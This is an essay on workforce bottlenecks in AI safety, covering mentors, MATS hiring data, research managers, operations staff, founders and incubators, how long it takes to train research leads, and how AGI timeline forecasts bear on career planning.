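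G Gordon Worley III disagreed about the supply of mentors. Worley had seen plenty of people mentor well inside an organised programme and then stop when it ended, which suggested they mainly needed someone to find them a mentee and arrange meetings.

MATS's growth supports Worley's view. The number of mentors rose about sixfold in three and a half years, and MATS turned down nearly three-quarters of applicants to mentor its winter 2026 cohort. A programme that rejects most would-be mentors is not desperately short of them, though some of those rejected may have been the moderately good mentors Arnold warned about. Zurek also found that many fellowships accept fewer people than they have room for, which would be odd if newcomers lacked only places with a mentor.

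The shortage is probably worse at the next stage. A researcher at an AI company can mentor a fellow for three months without promising anything afterwards. A nonprofit that hires the same fellow has to supervise them for years, usually with its own staff, and deal with the consequences if the hire turns out badly. Fellowships can therefore grow much faster than the number of jobs for their graduates.

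### What employers told MATS

MATS has interviewed employers twice. In early 2024 it held 31 interviews, lasting from 30 minutes to two hours, with senior researchers, heads of organisations, funders and others. *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (yams and Jones, 2024) reported the results without naming anyone or counting how many people held each view. The aim was to test the common claim that research leaders were the field's main shortage, and the interviews showed this was true mainly of medium-sized organisations.

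They sorted researchers into three types. Connectors develop new ideas about what to study. Iterators run experiments quickly and learn from each result. Amplifiers know enough about the research to be useful, but are best at managing people and projects and explaining the work. John Teichman used the same types in 23 more interviews for MATS in late 2025.

| | Demand in early 2024 | Demand in late 2025 |
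|---|---|---|
| Connectors | Low, except for people with a strong record | Most technical employers expected it to rise within two years |
| Iterators | Highest at AI companies and at groups with fewer than 10 staff | Still strong, but employers expected to need fewer juniors to carry out experiments |
| Amplifiers | Highest at groups with 10 to 30 staff | Growing, especially in policy |

In 2024 part of the trouble was that many applicants to MATS and similar programmes hoped to be connectors, while most small groups already had one, the founder, and needed iterators to test the founder's ideas. A typical interviewee might want 50 iterators, ten amplifiers to manage them, and one or two connectors. One reader objected, fairly, that asking existing organisations how many connectors they need is like asking a company how many chief executives it wants. A connector who starts a new organisation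 creates jobs for iterators, but no current employer would advertise that role.

By late 2025, Teichman's interviewees talked more about whom they could trust to work alone. They relied most on having worked with a candidate or on a recommendation from a researcher whose judgement they knew. They found ordinary academic references nearly useless, because every professor calls their students brilliant. Some employers thought even a three-month fellowship was too short to tell an independent researcher from one who did well under close supervision. Others wanted four-week trials, which would produce less research but let them try out four or five times as many people.

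Some large organisations had people free to supervise newcomers but could not get internal approval for more posts. AI companies also tended to have engineers they already employed build safety methods into their products, because outsiders cannot practise on the companies' systems. A fellowship is therefore poor preparation for some of the best-paid safety jobs, however good its mentors are.

Both studies rest on interviewers' impressions, and the 2025 interviews included few people from policy organisations. When a reader asked whether the 2024 predictions had come true, MATS replied that it had not formally checked. The finding about supervisors is still believable because it explains why employers with money reject people trained by good mentors. Indifference to juniors would not explain why the same employers also complain that they cannot grow.

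### Can research managers stretch senior researchers' time?

Much of a mentor's work requires no special scientific judgement, such as noticing that a fellow is stuck, helping them plan the next month, settling a quarrel with a collaborator and introducing them to possible employers. MATS has given this work to separate staff since the winter of 2022–23. Its research managers meet fellows one to one and support their projects, while mentors decide what is worth studying. MATS presents this arrangement, and its payments for fellows' housing and offices, as ways to make mentoring less of a burden for senior researchers.

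Zurek found that research managers were among the hardest research-related staff to recruit, though they should be easier to find than mentors. For jobs starting in January 2027, MATS's *Research Manager* (2026) asks for two to five years' experience in any of several areas, including project management, people management and technical research. Ryan Kidd of MATS told the podcast Into AI Safety that training amplifiers was the easiest way to improve the field's recruitment.

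In a discussion of the 2024 study, one of its authors estimated that a new manager lets an organisation hire five to ten more iterators. Crediting the manager with about half the team's output gives

½ × (5 to 10 employees) = 2.5 to 5 employees

By this estimate, a manager is worth several researchers if the organisation can find those researchers and could not have hired them without the manager. The estimate is a guess about managers in general, and many organisations fill the job by promoting a researcher, so they lose some of that person's research. But a member of Anthropic's interpretability team wrote in the same discussion that the team considered management its most important vacancy.

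There is little direct evidence that research managers save mentors' time. At MATS, the number of fellows per mentor fell from about 3.4 in winter 2022–23 to 1.2 in summer 2026, when it should have risen if research managers let each mentor take on more people. The fall doesn't rule out a benefit, because MATS may have preferred to recruit many mentors who each give a little time, and research managers may have helped persuade them.

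Former fellows do not single out research managers either. MATS (2026) asked alumni in 2025 how the programme had helped them, and 123 replied. Improved skills came first with 32 mentions, followed by a stronger CV with 30, professional connections with 24 and a mentor's reference with 21. Only 13 mentioned one-to-one support from MATS staff. A good research manager might have improved a fellow's skills or connections, so the survey doesn't show how much research managers helped. MATS could learn more by randomly assigning research managers to some mentors and not others, then recording how many hours each mentor spent and how the projects turned out.

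### The applicants' case

In the February 2026 discussion of 80,000 Hours' call for more people, applicants accepted that supervision was difficult but doubted that it explained everything. Nick argued that an employer with 300 good applicants picks whoever can start work with the least help, and that being able to choose this way is a sign that applicants are plentiful. During the pandemic, when technology companies really needed staff, they hired and trained people who did not quite fit. Their example only partly supports doing the same in AI safety, because many of them later laid people off, and a firm with 50,000 employees can survive bad hires that would ruin a group of ten. But Nick's view largely agrees with Teichman's, since employers with many junior applicants and few supervisors are both able and obliged to be picky.

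#### How noisy is selection?

Another participant, Anaeli V., thought the methods for choosing among applicants were so poor that if only a tenth as many people applied, the best of them would be hardly any worse. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* (2026) compared what MATS knew about fellows when they applied with the ratings mentors later gave them. The application data accounted for 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in ratings in three successive cohorts. A timed programming test was the worst predictor. In three cohorts, people who scored well on it were more likely to get in, but their mentors rated them no higher than other fellows.

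These figures probably make selection look worse than it is. They cover only people whom MATS admitted, 55 to 67 in each cohort, so mentors never rated the weakest applicants. Similarly, a basketball coach who picks only very tall players may find that height hardly predicts who scores most. Readers raised this objection to an earlier study of a student course, *Yale EA's Fellowship Application Scores were not Predictive*, though the course's organisers replied that in some academic terms they had admitted most applicants. Mentors' ratings are also imperfect, because a MATS mentor who liked a fellow tended to give high marks for everything.

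A rough calculation shows how much a larger pool is worth. Suppose an application score accounts for a quarter of the variation in later performance, which means a correlation of 0.5. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of 300 applicants will on average score 2.9 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 30 will score 2.0. Their expected performance, again in standard deviations above the average applicant, is

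0.5 × 2.9 = 1.45 with 300 applicants

0.5 × 2.0 = 1.0 with 30 applicants

So Anaeli V. was partly right. The employer gains something from the other 270 applications, but only half of what it would gain if it could judge people perfectly. That gain takes the employer little effort, because the applicants do most of the work. *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (2025) records that one unsuccessful applicant to MATS spent 22 hours applying, 13 of them on questions from particular mentors. If the 600 people who reached mentors in summer 2026 spent 20 hours each and the other 1,600 spent four, together they spent about 18,000 hours, or roughly nine working years, to fill 120 places.

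One participant liked the idea of closing applications after the first 70 or so. This would save many people's time, but it would favour those who hear about jobs early, who tend to already know someone in the field.

#### What does "fit" mean?

Conor Barnes said that impressive applicants often lack the right background. Alex Parry, drawing on conversations with mid-career professionals, replied that many organisations preferred candidates with a couple of years inside effective altruism to outsiders who had held much more responsible jobs. Ula Zarosa, who defended employers, partly agreed, saying that experienced people lacked good courses that would quickly teach them how people in the movement think.

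MATS's data give some support to Parry's complaint. A reference from an AI safety organisation was more strongly associated with selection than any other kind of reference. It was only modestly associated with later ratings, and most of that link disappeared once MATS accounted for the rest of the application. Such references may still help employers avoid disastrous hires, which would barely affect average ratings. But they favour people who have already had a job or fellowship in the field, so equally able applicants can have very different chances.

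Teichman's interviewees suggested that mentors give every departing fellow a structured assessment covering independence, judgement, speed and communication. Employers who did not know the mentor could then at least compare fellows on the same criteria, though this would not help people who never got a fellowship.

#### Should people with little chance apply?

Programmes have reasons to encourage applications even when they expect to reject nearly all of them. Pivotal's *Should I Apply to a 3.5% Acceptance-Rate Fellowship?* points out that an individual's chance may be well above the average. This is true of strong applicants, but it means that most of the others have a chance below 3.5%, and applicants cannot tell from the average which group they are in. A programme could help by publishing what successful applicants had already done, or by setting a ten-minute task before one that takes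 ten hours.

Rejections could also be more informative. Zurek suggests telling people when they met the standard and lost out only because there was no room, and passing their names to similar programmes if they agree. It is useful to know about a near miss, since people who reapply to MATS do better than first-time applicants, mostly because more of them get through the early stages. MATS put about 63 people on its waiting list in summer 2026. Its mentors had already read their applications, so another fellowship or employer could interview them without advertising for hundreds more applicants.

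## Are founders, managers and operations staff in short supply?

A researcher who does well in a fellowship still needs somewhere to work. An organisation pays its staff on time, gives them managers and an office, keeps accounts that funders will accept, and decides which projects to stop. Donors can pay researchers directly, but independent work on a short grant is insecure, and few people with families will risk it. AI safety could therefore have plenty of money and able researchers and still produce little more, because too few organisations can take them on. The absorptive capacity of an organisation or field is the speed at which it can take on money or staff without losing quality, and it depends heavily on founders, managers and operations staff.

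### Why hiring is slow

In the early 2010s people often asked the charity evaluator GiveWell why it did not hire more staff, since it was overstretched and had the money. GiveWell replied in *We can’t (simply) buy capacity* (2013) that hiring often lowers an organisation's capacity before raising it. A new analyst's work is useful only once senior staff can rely on it, and that takes training, feedback and checking. CVs and short interviews had predicted very little about how recruits would perform, as some apparent stars had done badly and some borderline candidates had become some of the best recruits. GiveWell preferred trial periods, which took up still more senior time. It also rarely assigned work that senior staff had not done themselves, because otherwise they could not judge the results.

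Some invented figures show how long the investment can take to pay off. Suppose a new analyst needs 12 hours a week of a senior colleague's time for six months, and three hours a week after that. The analyst produces ten hours of usable work a week at first and 35 later. If an hour of the senior person's time is worth two of the analyst's, the weekly gain is

first six months: 10 − (2 × 12) = −14 hours

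afterwards: 35 − (2 × 3) = 29 hours

The organisation loses 364 hours in the first 26 weeks and needs almost 13 more weeks to recover them. At GiveWell, finding someone and waiting for them to start could take another six to 12 months. On these numbers, a grant for a new post would bring no net benefit for 15 to 21 months, and if an analyst left after six months, the organisation would be worse off. This is also why GiveWell valued a donation it could expect every year far more than one that might not be repeated.

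Growth brings other problems. In *The Absorption Problem*, the chief executive of GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to poor people, notes that ten colleagues form 45 pairs who may need to coordinate, while 100 form 4,950. GiveDirectly went from delivering $40 million a year to about $250 million in 2020. Many staff burned out, and the chief executive thinks that in several places only luck prevented a catastrophe. A research group in one office is easier to run than a charity with field staff in a dozen countries, but some problems grow with headcount anywhere. The chief executive cites a benchmark of 15 serious complaints, such as harassment or discrimination, per 1,000 employees a year. At that rate, a group of ten would face one every six or seven years and could improvise, but a group of 70 would face about one a year and would need somebody who knows how to investigate it.

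Founding new organisations avoids some of these problems. Ten groups of ten people contain 450 pairs of colleagues in total, compared with 4,950 in one group of 100. But the ten groups need ten directors, ten sets of accounts and ten people to run operations. Whether AI safety should grow by founding organisations or enlarging existing ones depends partly on how hard it is to find directors and operations staff.

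### Operations staff

In March 2018 Benjamin Todd and Roman Duda of 80,000 Hours called operations management one of the biggest bottlenecks in effective altruism. Their article, now titled *Operations management in high-impact organisations*, argues that good operations staff make everyone else more productive. At the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, for instance, researchers reportedly spent more than 95% of their working time on research. If ten researchers would otherwise lose a quarter of their time to administration, freeing them to that extent adds

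10 × (95% − 75%) = 2 researchers' worth of work

One person who achieved this would be worth two researchers, and more in a larger group, until the work became too much for one person.

Leaders of effective altruist organisations seemed to agree. In 80,000 Hours' June 2018 survey, they named the skills their own organisations would need, and operations received twice as many votes as the year before. Many organisations were growing from about five staff to 30 or more, a stage at which informal arrangements stop working. But the article had appeared only three months before the survey, so some leaders may have been repeating it.

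Organisations can hire from ordinary businesses for some operations jobs. GiveWell had outsourced its bookkeeping and simple web development without much trouble, because it could define the work clearly and a CV showed whether somebody had done it before. 80,000 Hours made a similar exception for accounting and legal advice. Running a programme is harder to hand over because it involves deciding whom to invite to a conference, how to design a fair hiring round, or how much legal risk to take over a visa, and each decision requires knowing what the organisation is trying to achieve.

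80,000 Hours also found that people less interested in effective altruism were more likely to leave, and that outsiders could struggle in offices where colleagues expected numerical guesses and blunt feedback. Not all of the 12 people it consulted thought a shared outlook was that important. Some of these problems come from the employers' own culture, which employers could explain better to newcomers.

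*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026) makes a similar distinction. Weronika Zurek writes that organisations can usually hire finance and legal staff from outside the field, but need people who know the field to run programmes or manage talent. In small organisations, almost every operations job requires some of this knowledge. The scarcest people are potential heads of operations and chiefs of staff, who need both experience and commitment to the mission. Employers mostly find committed juniors, or experienced managers who lack that commitment. An empty senior post can also stop an organisation from hiring several researchers, because nobody has time to run the recruitment or set up the systems a larger team needs.

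The evidence for this claim is limited, since Zurek relied on five interviews with senior operations professionals and on other unpublished data. But the claim helps explain why employers had disagreed about whether operations staff were scarce. One who recruited for fully remote organisations never noticed a shortage, and saw the number of highly skilled candidates per hiring round rise from two or three in 2018 to about ten a few years later. Employers who wanted people in expensive cities such as San Francisco and London had more trouble. Those who insisted there was a shortage were often thinking of chiefs of staff. Junior operations staff therefore do not seem scarce, at least for employers that offer remote work and decent pay.

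Few programmes train people for the senior jobs. The Generator Residency, a three-month programme in Berkeley for people who do not specialise in research, had 27 residents in its first cohort, according to *What 27 AI safety generalists are building this summer* (2026). Some worked as chiefs of staff at new and growing organisations. Zurek projects that technical research fellowships will produce at least 74 graduates this year for each Generator resident.

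Employers may also be looking in too few places. Zurek wrote that almost no groups outside AI safety had experienced field-builders, apart from organisers in effective altruism. When a reader doubted this, Zurek replied that such people exist but are hard to find because they have different job titles and no common professional community. Another commenter still called the claim astounding, since environmental, labour and religious movements have spent decades recruiting and organising people, and the Sierra Club alone has chapters in every American state. If such people are merely hard to find, employers could pay a recruiter to look for them. An experienced union organiser would have to learn a lot about AI, but employers who hire recent graduates with that knowledge would still have to wait for them to learn how to run an organisation.

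### The case for founding more organisations

In 2023 a founder of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception and other dangerous behaviour, argued that the field needed many more organisations. Apollo's first hiring round had attracted enough good applicants to staff several other organisations. The founder guessed that there were between two and 20 able people for every available place. The lower figure counted people who could contribute within a month, and the higher one included those who would need up to six months and decent mentoring. The founder wanted the field to grow tenfold every two years, and existing employers could not take people on fast enough for that. By McAleese's counts, the field grew less than threefold between 2022 and 2025.

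The founder thought that even a high failure rate among new groups would do little harm, because many of the staff would otherwise not have worked on AI safety and could take their new skills to another group. Funders could encourage people to start groups by offering a standard grant, for example $250,000 to $500,000 to support five people for six months.

Some people replied that the field lacked research plans good enough to build an organisation around. The founder answered that a new group could spend its first year repeating and extending other people's work, and that researchers learn to lead by leading. The founder gave a similar answer to those who thought mentors were the real shortage, saying that many potential mentors worked at large AI companies, where they had little reason to teach newcomers, and that new organisations would give more people a chance to practise. A senior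 grantmaker at Open Philanthropy welcomed more organisations but warned readers not to assume that they would easily get its money.

How much a new organisation adds depends on where its staff come from. If ten people who would otherwise leave the field start a group and do useful work, the field gains all ten. Suppose instead that two senior researchers, each supervising four juniors elsewhere, leave to start a group that supervises eight. Their old employers can then supervise eight fewer. Unless someone else takes over the old teams, the field gains nothing and has another payroll to run. The 2023 argument is strongest for founders who are not already managing other people, but funders find those founders hardest to trust.

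#### From a fellowship to an institute

Apollo began among people at MATS. Its founder recommended such programmes as places to try out an organisation, because participants meet many potential colleagues and don't have to commit for long. Two to five people can work together for half a year on independent grants, then part without embarrassment if they can't agree on a direction. They hardly need operations staff at this stage. An established charity can act as their fiscal sponsor, meaning it hosts the group legally, manages its money and may help with administration.

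A group that wants to become permanent then needs longer funding, its own operations staff and a public hiring round. Apollo's founder had expected operations to be a serious obstacle but found plenty of good people who wanted the work. Management was harder, though the founder thought the main thing was to make it a priority. Three years later, Apollo was one of the four outside organisations that OpenAI invited to assess its models on site. Apollo is only one success, and the groups that disbanded after six months rarely write about their experience.

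#### Why do few people try?

In most industries, running an organisation brings more pay and prestige than a specialist job. Zurek thinks leaders in AI safety often get no more of either than researchers do, even though founders take on far more risk and responsibility. People drawn to a field devoted to reducing risk may also be unusually cautious, though this is speculation.

Founders also need credibility with funders and incubators, which they usually earn through research. The fellowships that provide this credibility tend to reject people whose main strength is running things. Zurek believes a significant share of nonprofit leaders are or used to be researchers. Some do the job very well, but skill at research doesn't guarantee skill at management. MATS has begun to offer another way in. Its *Ross Matican & Mike McCormick (Halcyon Futures)* describes a fellowship stream for people who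 want to build products and organisations.

### What incubators have produced

Incubators try to make founding less risky. Catalyze Impact's *AI safety incubation program* helps participants test possible co-founders, introduces them to mentors and donors, and offers a stipend to those who ask. Catalyze Impact's *AI safety seed funding network* suggests that $50,000 to $300,000 can be enough to launch a nonprofit. Seldon Labs backs companies that sell AI security and assurance, while Halcyon Futures recruits people who have had senior careers in business, technology or policy. In 2023, Rethink Priorities instead chose projects first and then looked for people to lead them.

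| Programme | Organisations | Reported funding |
|---|---|---|
| Rethink Priorities, April–December 2023 | 1 about to launch | about $65,000 to start |
| Catalyze Impact, winter 2024–25 | 11 | initial funding for some |
| Seldon Lab, first batch | several, including Andon Labs and Lucid Computing | over $10 million |
| Halcyon Futures, first two years | more than 20 | over $300 million |

The Halcyon figures come from its founder, Mike McCormick, quoted in Founder Lodge's *Halcyon Futures*. They work out to an average of up to $15 million per organisation, but one or two large companies could account for most of the total. Halcyon supplied very little of the money as grants. Grantable's *Halcyon Futures Inc* lists three grants by the nonprofit in 2024, totalling $185,000, though Halcyon also has an investment arm. Experienced founders with good connections might have raised much of the $300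 million without Halcyon.

Seldon Lab reports that companies in its first batch sold products to Anthropic and xAI. This is better evidence that somebody wanted their work, but a customer's needs may differ from the public's. Catalyze Impact set a clearer test in advance. According to *AI safety research organization incubator*, it wanted at least 30% of its organisations, or four of the 11, to raise more than $1 million each within a year. When Catalyze introduced the organisations, it was too early to tell whether they would meet this target.

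The Rethink Priorities attempt is the most informative because its leader, Snodin, explained in *Incubating AI x-risk projects* what went wrong. The team listed about 300 ideas, seriously considered 19, and looked for founders for four. After about two and a half years of staff time, it had launched one project, a programme to prepare students for careers in American policy. The team also ran an advocacy project itself. Snodin found fewer strong founders than expected, partly because founders needed to know the field well and care about its risks, which ruled out many ordinary entrepreneurs.

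But Snodin put the shortage of money first. Funders set a higher bar than the team expected and were sceptical of incubators, so the team could not offer founders much financial security. That may have kept the most experienced candidates away. The team also completed only one full founder search. Several promising potential founders, who were already well connected among people working on such risks, asked the team for help without being approached. The attempt shows that it is difficult to match a stranger to somebody else's idea, but it is weak evidence that the field has too few founders.

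*Founder in Residence*, an informal planning note, claims that AI safety has not had a single successful incubator, and that the field has many ideas but is bad at carrying them out. When Yanni asked on the Effective Altruism Forum how to get more AI safety companies started, Charity Entrepreneurship, an established incubator for other causes, replied that it had turned down frequent offers of money to work on AI because it did not consider AI a top cause. It also suggested asking why other incubators had produced so little when the field had substantial funding and unused talent.

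The note's verdict is too harsh if Halcyon's or Seldon's figures are even roughly right. Newer programmes also differ from the ones that disappointed people. Manifund and Lightcone's *Surplus* offered software founders $100,000 and 12 weeks in Berkeley this summer. Constellation, a Berkeley research centre, used to run a four-month incubator that accepted people without an idea. Its new six-month residency starts in January 2027 and is for founders who have already chosen an idea. Constellation argues that money matters at this stage but good colleagues and candid feedback are scarcer. It has an interest in saying so because it provides both, but it also expects most of the teams it accepts to have funding already.

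### How would a shortage of founders show?

Zurek searched about three years of posts and documents and found no solid evidence that AI safety has too few founders. Nobody seems to count how many organisations start each year. Zurek guesses that the number is in the low tens, that fewer survive, and that perhaps a few achieve much. Leaders surveyed in 2018 gave founding skills a middling rank. Nine named them as a need of their own organisation, and 14 as a need of the whole movement. But leaders of existing organisations are poorly placed to judge the need for founders, because their own organisations have no vacancy for one.

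Vacant leadership posts would be better evidence of a shortage, if employers reported how long each had been open and what salary it offered. Zurek has heard of a few organisations that searched for a leader for a long time. Others may have given the job to a researcher who took it out of duty, which would hide the shortage. A survey could find these cases by asking directors whether they would hand over the job to a good replacement.

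Incubators could publish how many places they left empty and why. Seldon Labs planned for five to ten teams in its second batch and got six, which does not suggest a severe shortage of founders. Neither do Catalyze's 11 organisations, since it had planned for only eight researchers and eight entrepreneurs. Constellation has room for three to six teams in January. Taking only three because no others were good enough would suggest a shortage of founders, while turning away many strong teams would suggest a shortage of places.

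The most direct evidence of a shortage would be projects that have funding available but nobody to lead them, and Coefficient Giving seems to have some. Its *Project Tailwind* (2026) calls for people to start AI safety organisations, describes "top talent" as the bottleneck, and offers a bounty to anyone who refers a successful founder. The bounty is stronger evidence than a survey answer, because a funder would be unlikely to pay for referrals if enough good founders were already applying. But Coefficient Giving wants people with an entrepreneur's drive who care more about solving the problem than making a profit, and few applicants in any field may meet that standard. Coefficient Giving could help settle the question by reporting, in a year, how many of the projects it wanted to fund had found a leader and how many capable founders it had turned away.

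## Can senior researchers be trained in time?

A new organisation needs someone who can decide what its researchers should work on. Fellowships train thousands of junior researchers a year, but they last only three months, and learning to make these decisions takes years. Many people in the field expect AI to outperform human researchers before long, and a newly trained senior researcher might then have little to add.

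### What senior researchers do

A competent junior can take a question someone else has chosen, write the code, run the experiments and report the results. In *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD*, Adam Gleave, co-founder of the research nonprofit FAR.AI, describes a more senior role, the "research lead". A research lead thinks of new projects, rejects most of them, and decides what to do next when results come in. A lead with a distinct line of research can also supervise juniors who work on it.

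Research leads need research taste, which most newcomers lack. Chris Olah's *Research Taste Exercises* (2021) defines it roughly as the ability to choose good problems, but Neel Nanda's *My research process* also includes knowing which odd results are worth investigating and which experiment would distinguish between two explanations.

Nanda thinks research taste is mostly learned, but slowly, because feedback takes so long. A researcher may find out within hours or days whether an experiment worked, but may wait months or years to find out whether a research problem was a good choice. A mentor shortens the wait. Gleave estimates that testing an idea could easily take six months, and in that time a newcomer who brings a mentor one idea a week gets the mentor's opinion on about 25. Nanda advises trainees to guess the mentor's answer before hearing it, so that they learn from each wrong guess.

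### How long it has taken

Gleave estimates that it takes around five years to become a research lead. That is about as long as a doctorate, which takes three to seven years depending on the country, according to *Why you shouldn't do a PhD*. Gleave spent about five years on a doctorate at Berkeley and co-founded FAR.AI around the end of it.

Others have become senior researchers faster. Nanda finished a mathematics degree in 2020 and was leading an interpretability team at Google DeepMind about three years later, without a doctorate. Olah, who co-founded Anthropic and leads its interpretability research, has no university degree. A commenter on Ryan Kidd's *Aspiring AI safety researchers should ~argmax over AGI timelines* knew of several highly respected senior researchers with only a few years' experience. The commenter also knew of a few people who had made useful contributions in their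 first year, generally after earlier work in machine learning.

These are all success stories, and nobody has published how long the typical researcher takes to become senior or how many never do. "Senior" is also relative, because in a field that has grown by about a quarter each year, someone with four years' experience has worked in it longer than most colleagues.

It is also unclear how much doctorates themselves help to produce research leads. One critic of Gleave's essay objected that many programmes teach bad methods and obscure writing, and sometimes reward fraud. Gleave agreed that students should avoid supervisors who do this, but replied that even an ordinary programme teaches habits such as comparing a result with a baseline and repeating an experiment before believing it. Gleave often found these habits missing from the work of safety researchers who had neither a doctorate nor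 a close mentor. Engineers at companies learn to carry out experiments faster than doctoral students do, but they seldom choose the research question. An employer that let its engineers choose some projects, and told them frankly which choices were poor, might train research leads about as well as a university.

### When does training pay for itself?

Suppose a senior researcher gives 20% of their time for four years to train one successor. If a senior-year is the work one senior researcher does in a year, the cost is

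20% × 4 years = 0.8 senior-years

The successor then does one senior-year of work per year, so the field recovers the senior researchers' time 0.8 years after training ends, or 4.8 years after it began. If half of all trainees leave the field when they finish, the field must train two people to get one successor. That doubles the senior time needed to 1.6 senior-years, which the field recovers 5.6 years after training began.

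This assumes trainees produce nothing for four years, but doctoral students spend most of their time on research. Suppose a trainee produces nothing in the first year, then 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 senior-years in the next three. The mentor still gives up 0.2 senior-years each year.

| End of year | Trainee's work so far | Mentor's time so far | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | −0.2 |
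| 3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 0.8 | +0.4 |

After three years, even the trainees who leave have now done more work than it took to train them, so losing half of the trainees at the end matters much less.

But the trainee might have done useful work without the training. If they could have produced 0.3 senior-years a year by carrying out other people's ideas with hardly any supervision, they would have produced 1.2 in four years, the same as they produced in training. The training again uses 0.8 senior-years, and the successor then produces only 0.7 a year more than they would have without it, so it takes about 5.1 years to break even. This figure applies to someone who gives up a safety job to train, while the three-year figure applies to the many fellowship graduates who would otherwise find no work in the field.

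Spending 20% of a mentor's time on a trainee is a heavy commitment. Gleave thinks most trainees need at least an hour with a mentor every other week, which is little more than 1% of a working year. Four years at that rate would take about 0.05 senior-years, which the trainee, once senior, would make up in under three weeks. If such light supervision is enough, the years a trainee spends in training are still a reason to hesitate, but mentors' time is not.

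### How many years are left?

The most alarming recent forecast is *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), published on 10 November 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. It considers when an AI company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, gave a similar warning six days later in Patel's podcast episode *Paul Christiano* (2026). In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Ege Erdil argued against Daniel Kokotajlo, one of Lifland's co-authors, that progress will be slower. Toby Ord's *Broad timelines* recommends planning for a wide range of dates. Lee's *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (2026) reports the latest forecast, which comes from LEAP, a panel of experts and practised forecasters.

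| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | AI replaces the best human AI researchers | likely in 2027 |
| Christiano | superintelligence able to overthrow a government | 1 in 3 within a year |
| Kokotajlo | AI more competent than any human expert | over 50% before 2029 |
| Erdil | the same | about 20% before 2029 |
| Ord | AI that could take over the world and is doubling the pace of science | 20% within five years, 50% by 2038 |
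| LEAP panel | AI beats top professionals at 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost | median 2050 |

The first two forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down. The forecasts are also for different events, so part of the disagreement is about what to count.

Forecasts have moved quickly, mostly towards earlier dates. In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, the group wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that its dates had barely changed and it was somewhat more confident. Three months later, after METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, all the authors expected AI to replace human AI researchers in 2027. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored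 18 months of predictions and found that the forecasters with the best record in geopolitics had underestimated AI most. This is a good reason to distrust the LEAP panel's forecast of 2050, especially as its members answered in April and May. But forecasts can change a lot in one autumn, so they are also a weak reason to abandon a four-year plan.

Since nobody knows the date, it helps to compare kinds of training over several horizons. If retraining takes t years, during which a person produces nothing, and then multiplies their output by m, they break even after

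m × t ÷ (m − 1) years

| Training | Breaks even after | Worth it with 2 years left? | 5 years? | 10 years? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six months' induction for an experienced recruit | 0.7 years | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| One year's retraining that doubles output | 2 years | Just | Yes | Yes |
| Four years with a mentor, counting only later work | 4.8 years | No | Barely | Yes |
| The same, if half of trainees leave | 5.6 years | No | No | Yes |
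| One year's retraining that adds 20% to output | 6 years | No | No | Yes |
| Five-year doctorate that triples output | 7.5 years | No | No | Yes |

The first row assumes that the recruit takes up 20% of a senior colleague's time for six months, then does half as much as a senior researcher. The doctorate would do better if the student's research were useful during the degree.

In *Your Biggest Lever*, a May 2026 podcast from The Cognitive Revolution, Todd argued that retraining makes sense even for someone with a five-year horizon. Todd gave the example of a year of retraining that raises output by 20%, and said the person would recoup the year in about four or five years. Recouping it would actually take five years after the retraining ends, or six in all. Over a five-year horizon, they would work four years at 1.2 times their old rate and produce 4.8 years' worth of output, slightly less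 than if they had never retrained. The advice does hold for anyone whose output would rise by more than 25%, and Todd thinks many people can manage that.

Todd also argues that plans should extend past the arrival of advanced AI, because the years just afterwards may offer some of the best chances to help. Todd therefore suggests that everyone plan for at least five to ten years. That is sensible for someone who will advise a government or run an organisation, but less so for someone training to do research that AI may do better by then.

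### How much leaders would pay to avoid waiting

In its 2018 survey, 80,000 Hours asked leaders of effective altruism organisations to think of their last good hire, or one at an organisation they knew. It then asked how many years later two equally able people could have appeared and still been as valuable as that one person. The median of 24 answers was two years.

If two people hired two years from now are worth one hired today, the value of a hire halves every two years, which implies a discount rate of 41% a year. A tenth of respondents gave six years or more, which implies a rate of 12% or less. Three respondents said six months, which implies 300%.

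80,000 Hours called the rates "astonishingly high" and warned readers not to change their careers because of them. Some respondents had seen little use for a second person with the same skills, which was not what the question was meant to measure. Others may have had good reasons to be impatient, since a project can fail for lack of one person and an early recruit can help find and manage the next.

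Even taken literally, the median answer does not rule out slow training. At that rate a career that begins in four years is worth 25% of one that begins today. The first four years of a long career account for the other 75%, so a mentor who gives up a fifth of their time during those years loses

20% × 75% = 15% of a career

The field gains 25% and loses 15%. If half the trainees leave, the loss doubles to 30% and the training is no longer worthwhile. Leaders this impatient should therefore care a lot about whether their trainees stay.

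### Planning for early or late AI

People who favour acting now argue that a year's work is worth more if AI comes soon. A commenter on Ord's essay put the chance of fully automated AI research at 25% within two and a half years and 50% within five. If it came that soon, the commenter argued, few people would have worked on the dangers beforehand, the dangers would be greater, and researchers could aim at systems much like today's. Work on early scenarios also tends to remain useful if AI comes later, whereas the reverse is less often true. On this view, the field should have its senior people work on immediate problems and recruit others who already have the skills it needs.

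Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, an Anthropic scientist, has drawn a similar conclusion for young academics. 虎嗅网's *Anthropic科学家：若AGI三年内到来，传统学术职业规划面临重构* (2026) reports a talk in which he warned that if AI matches people within three years, the usual route from doctorate to permanent post is no longer a safe plan. He also said that a single prompt might soon outdo two years of a student's work.

Ord answers that long projects lose less of their value than people suppose. A book takes about five years to have its effect, and Ord sees a one-in-five chance that transformative AI arrives first, which leaves 80% of the book's expected value. Ord applies the same reasoning to doctorates, career changes and training students, and guesses that someone whose best option takes five to ten years to produce results should still choose it about half the time. Ord also told Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours that transformative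 AI was possible within nine months, and wanted governments to prepare for it arriving that soon as well as later.

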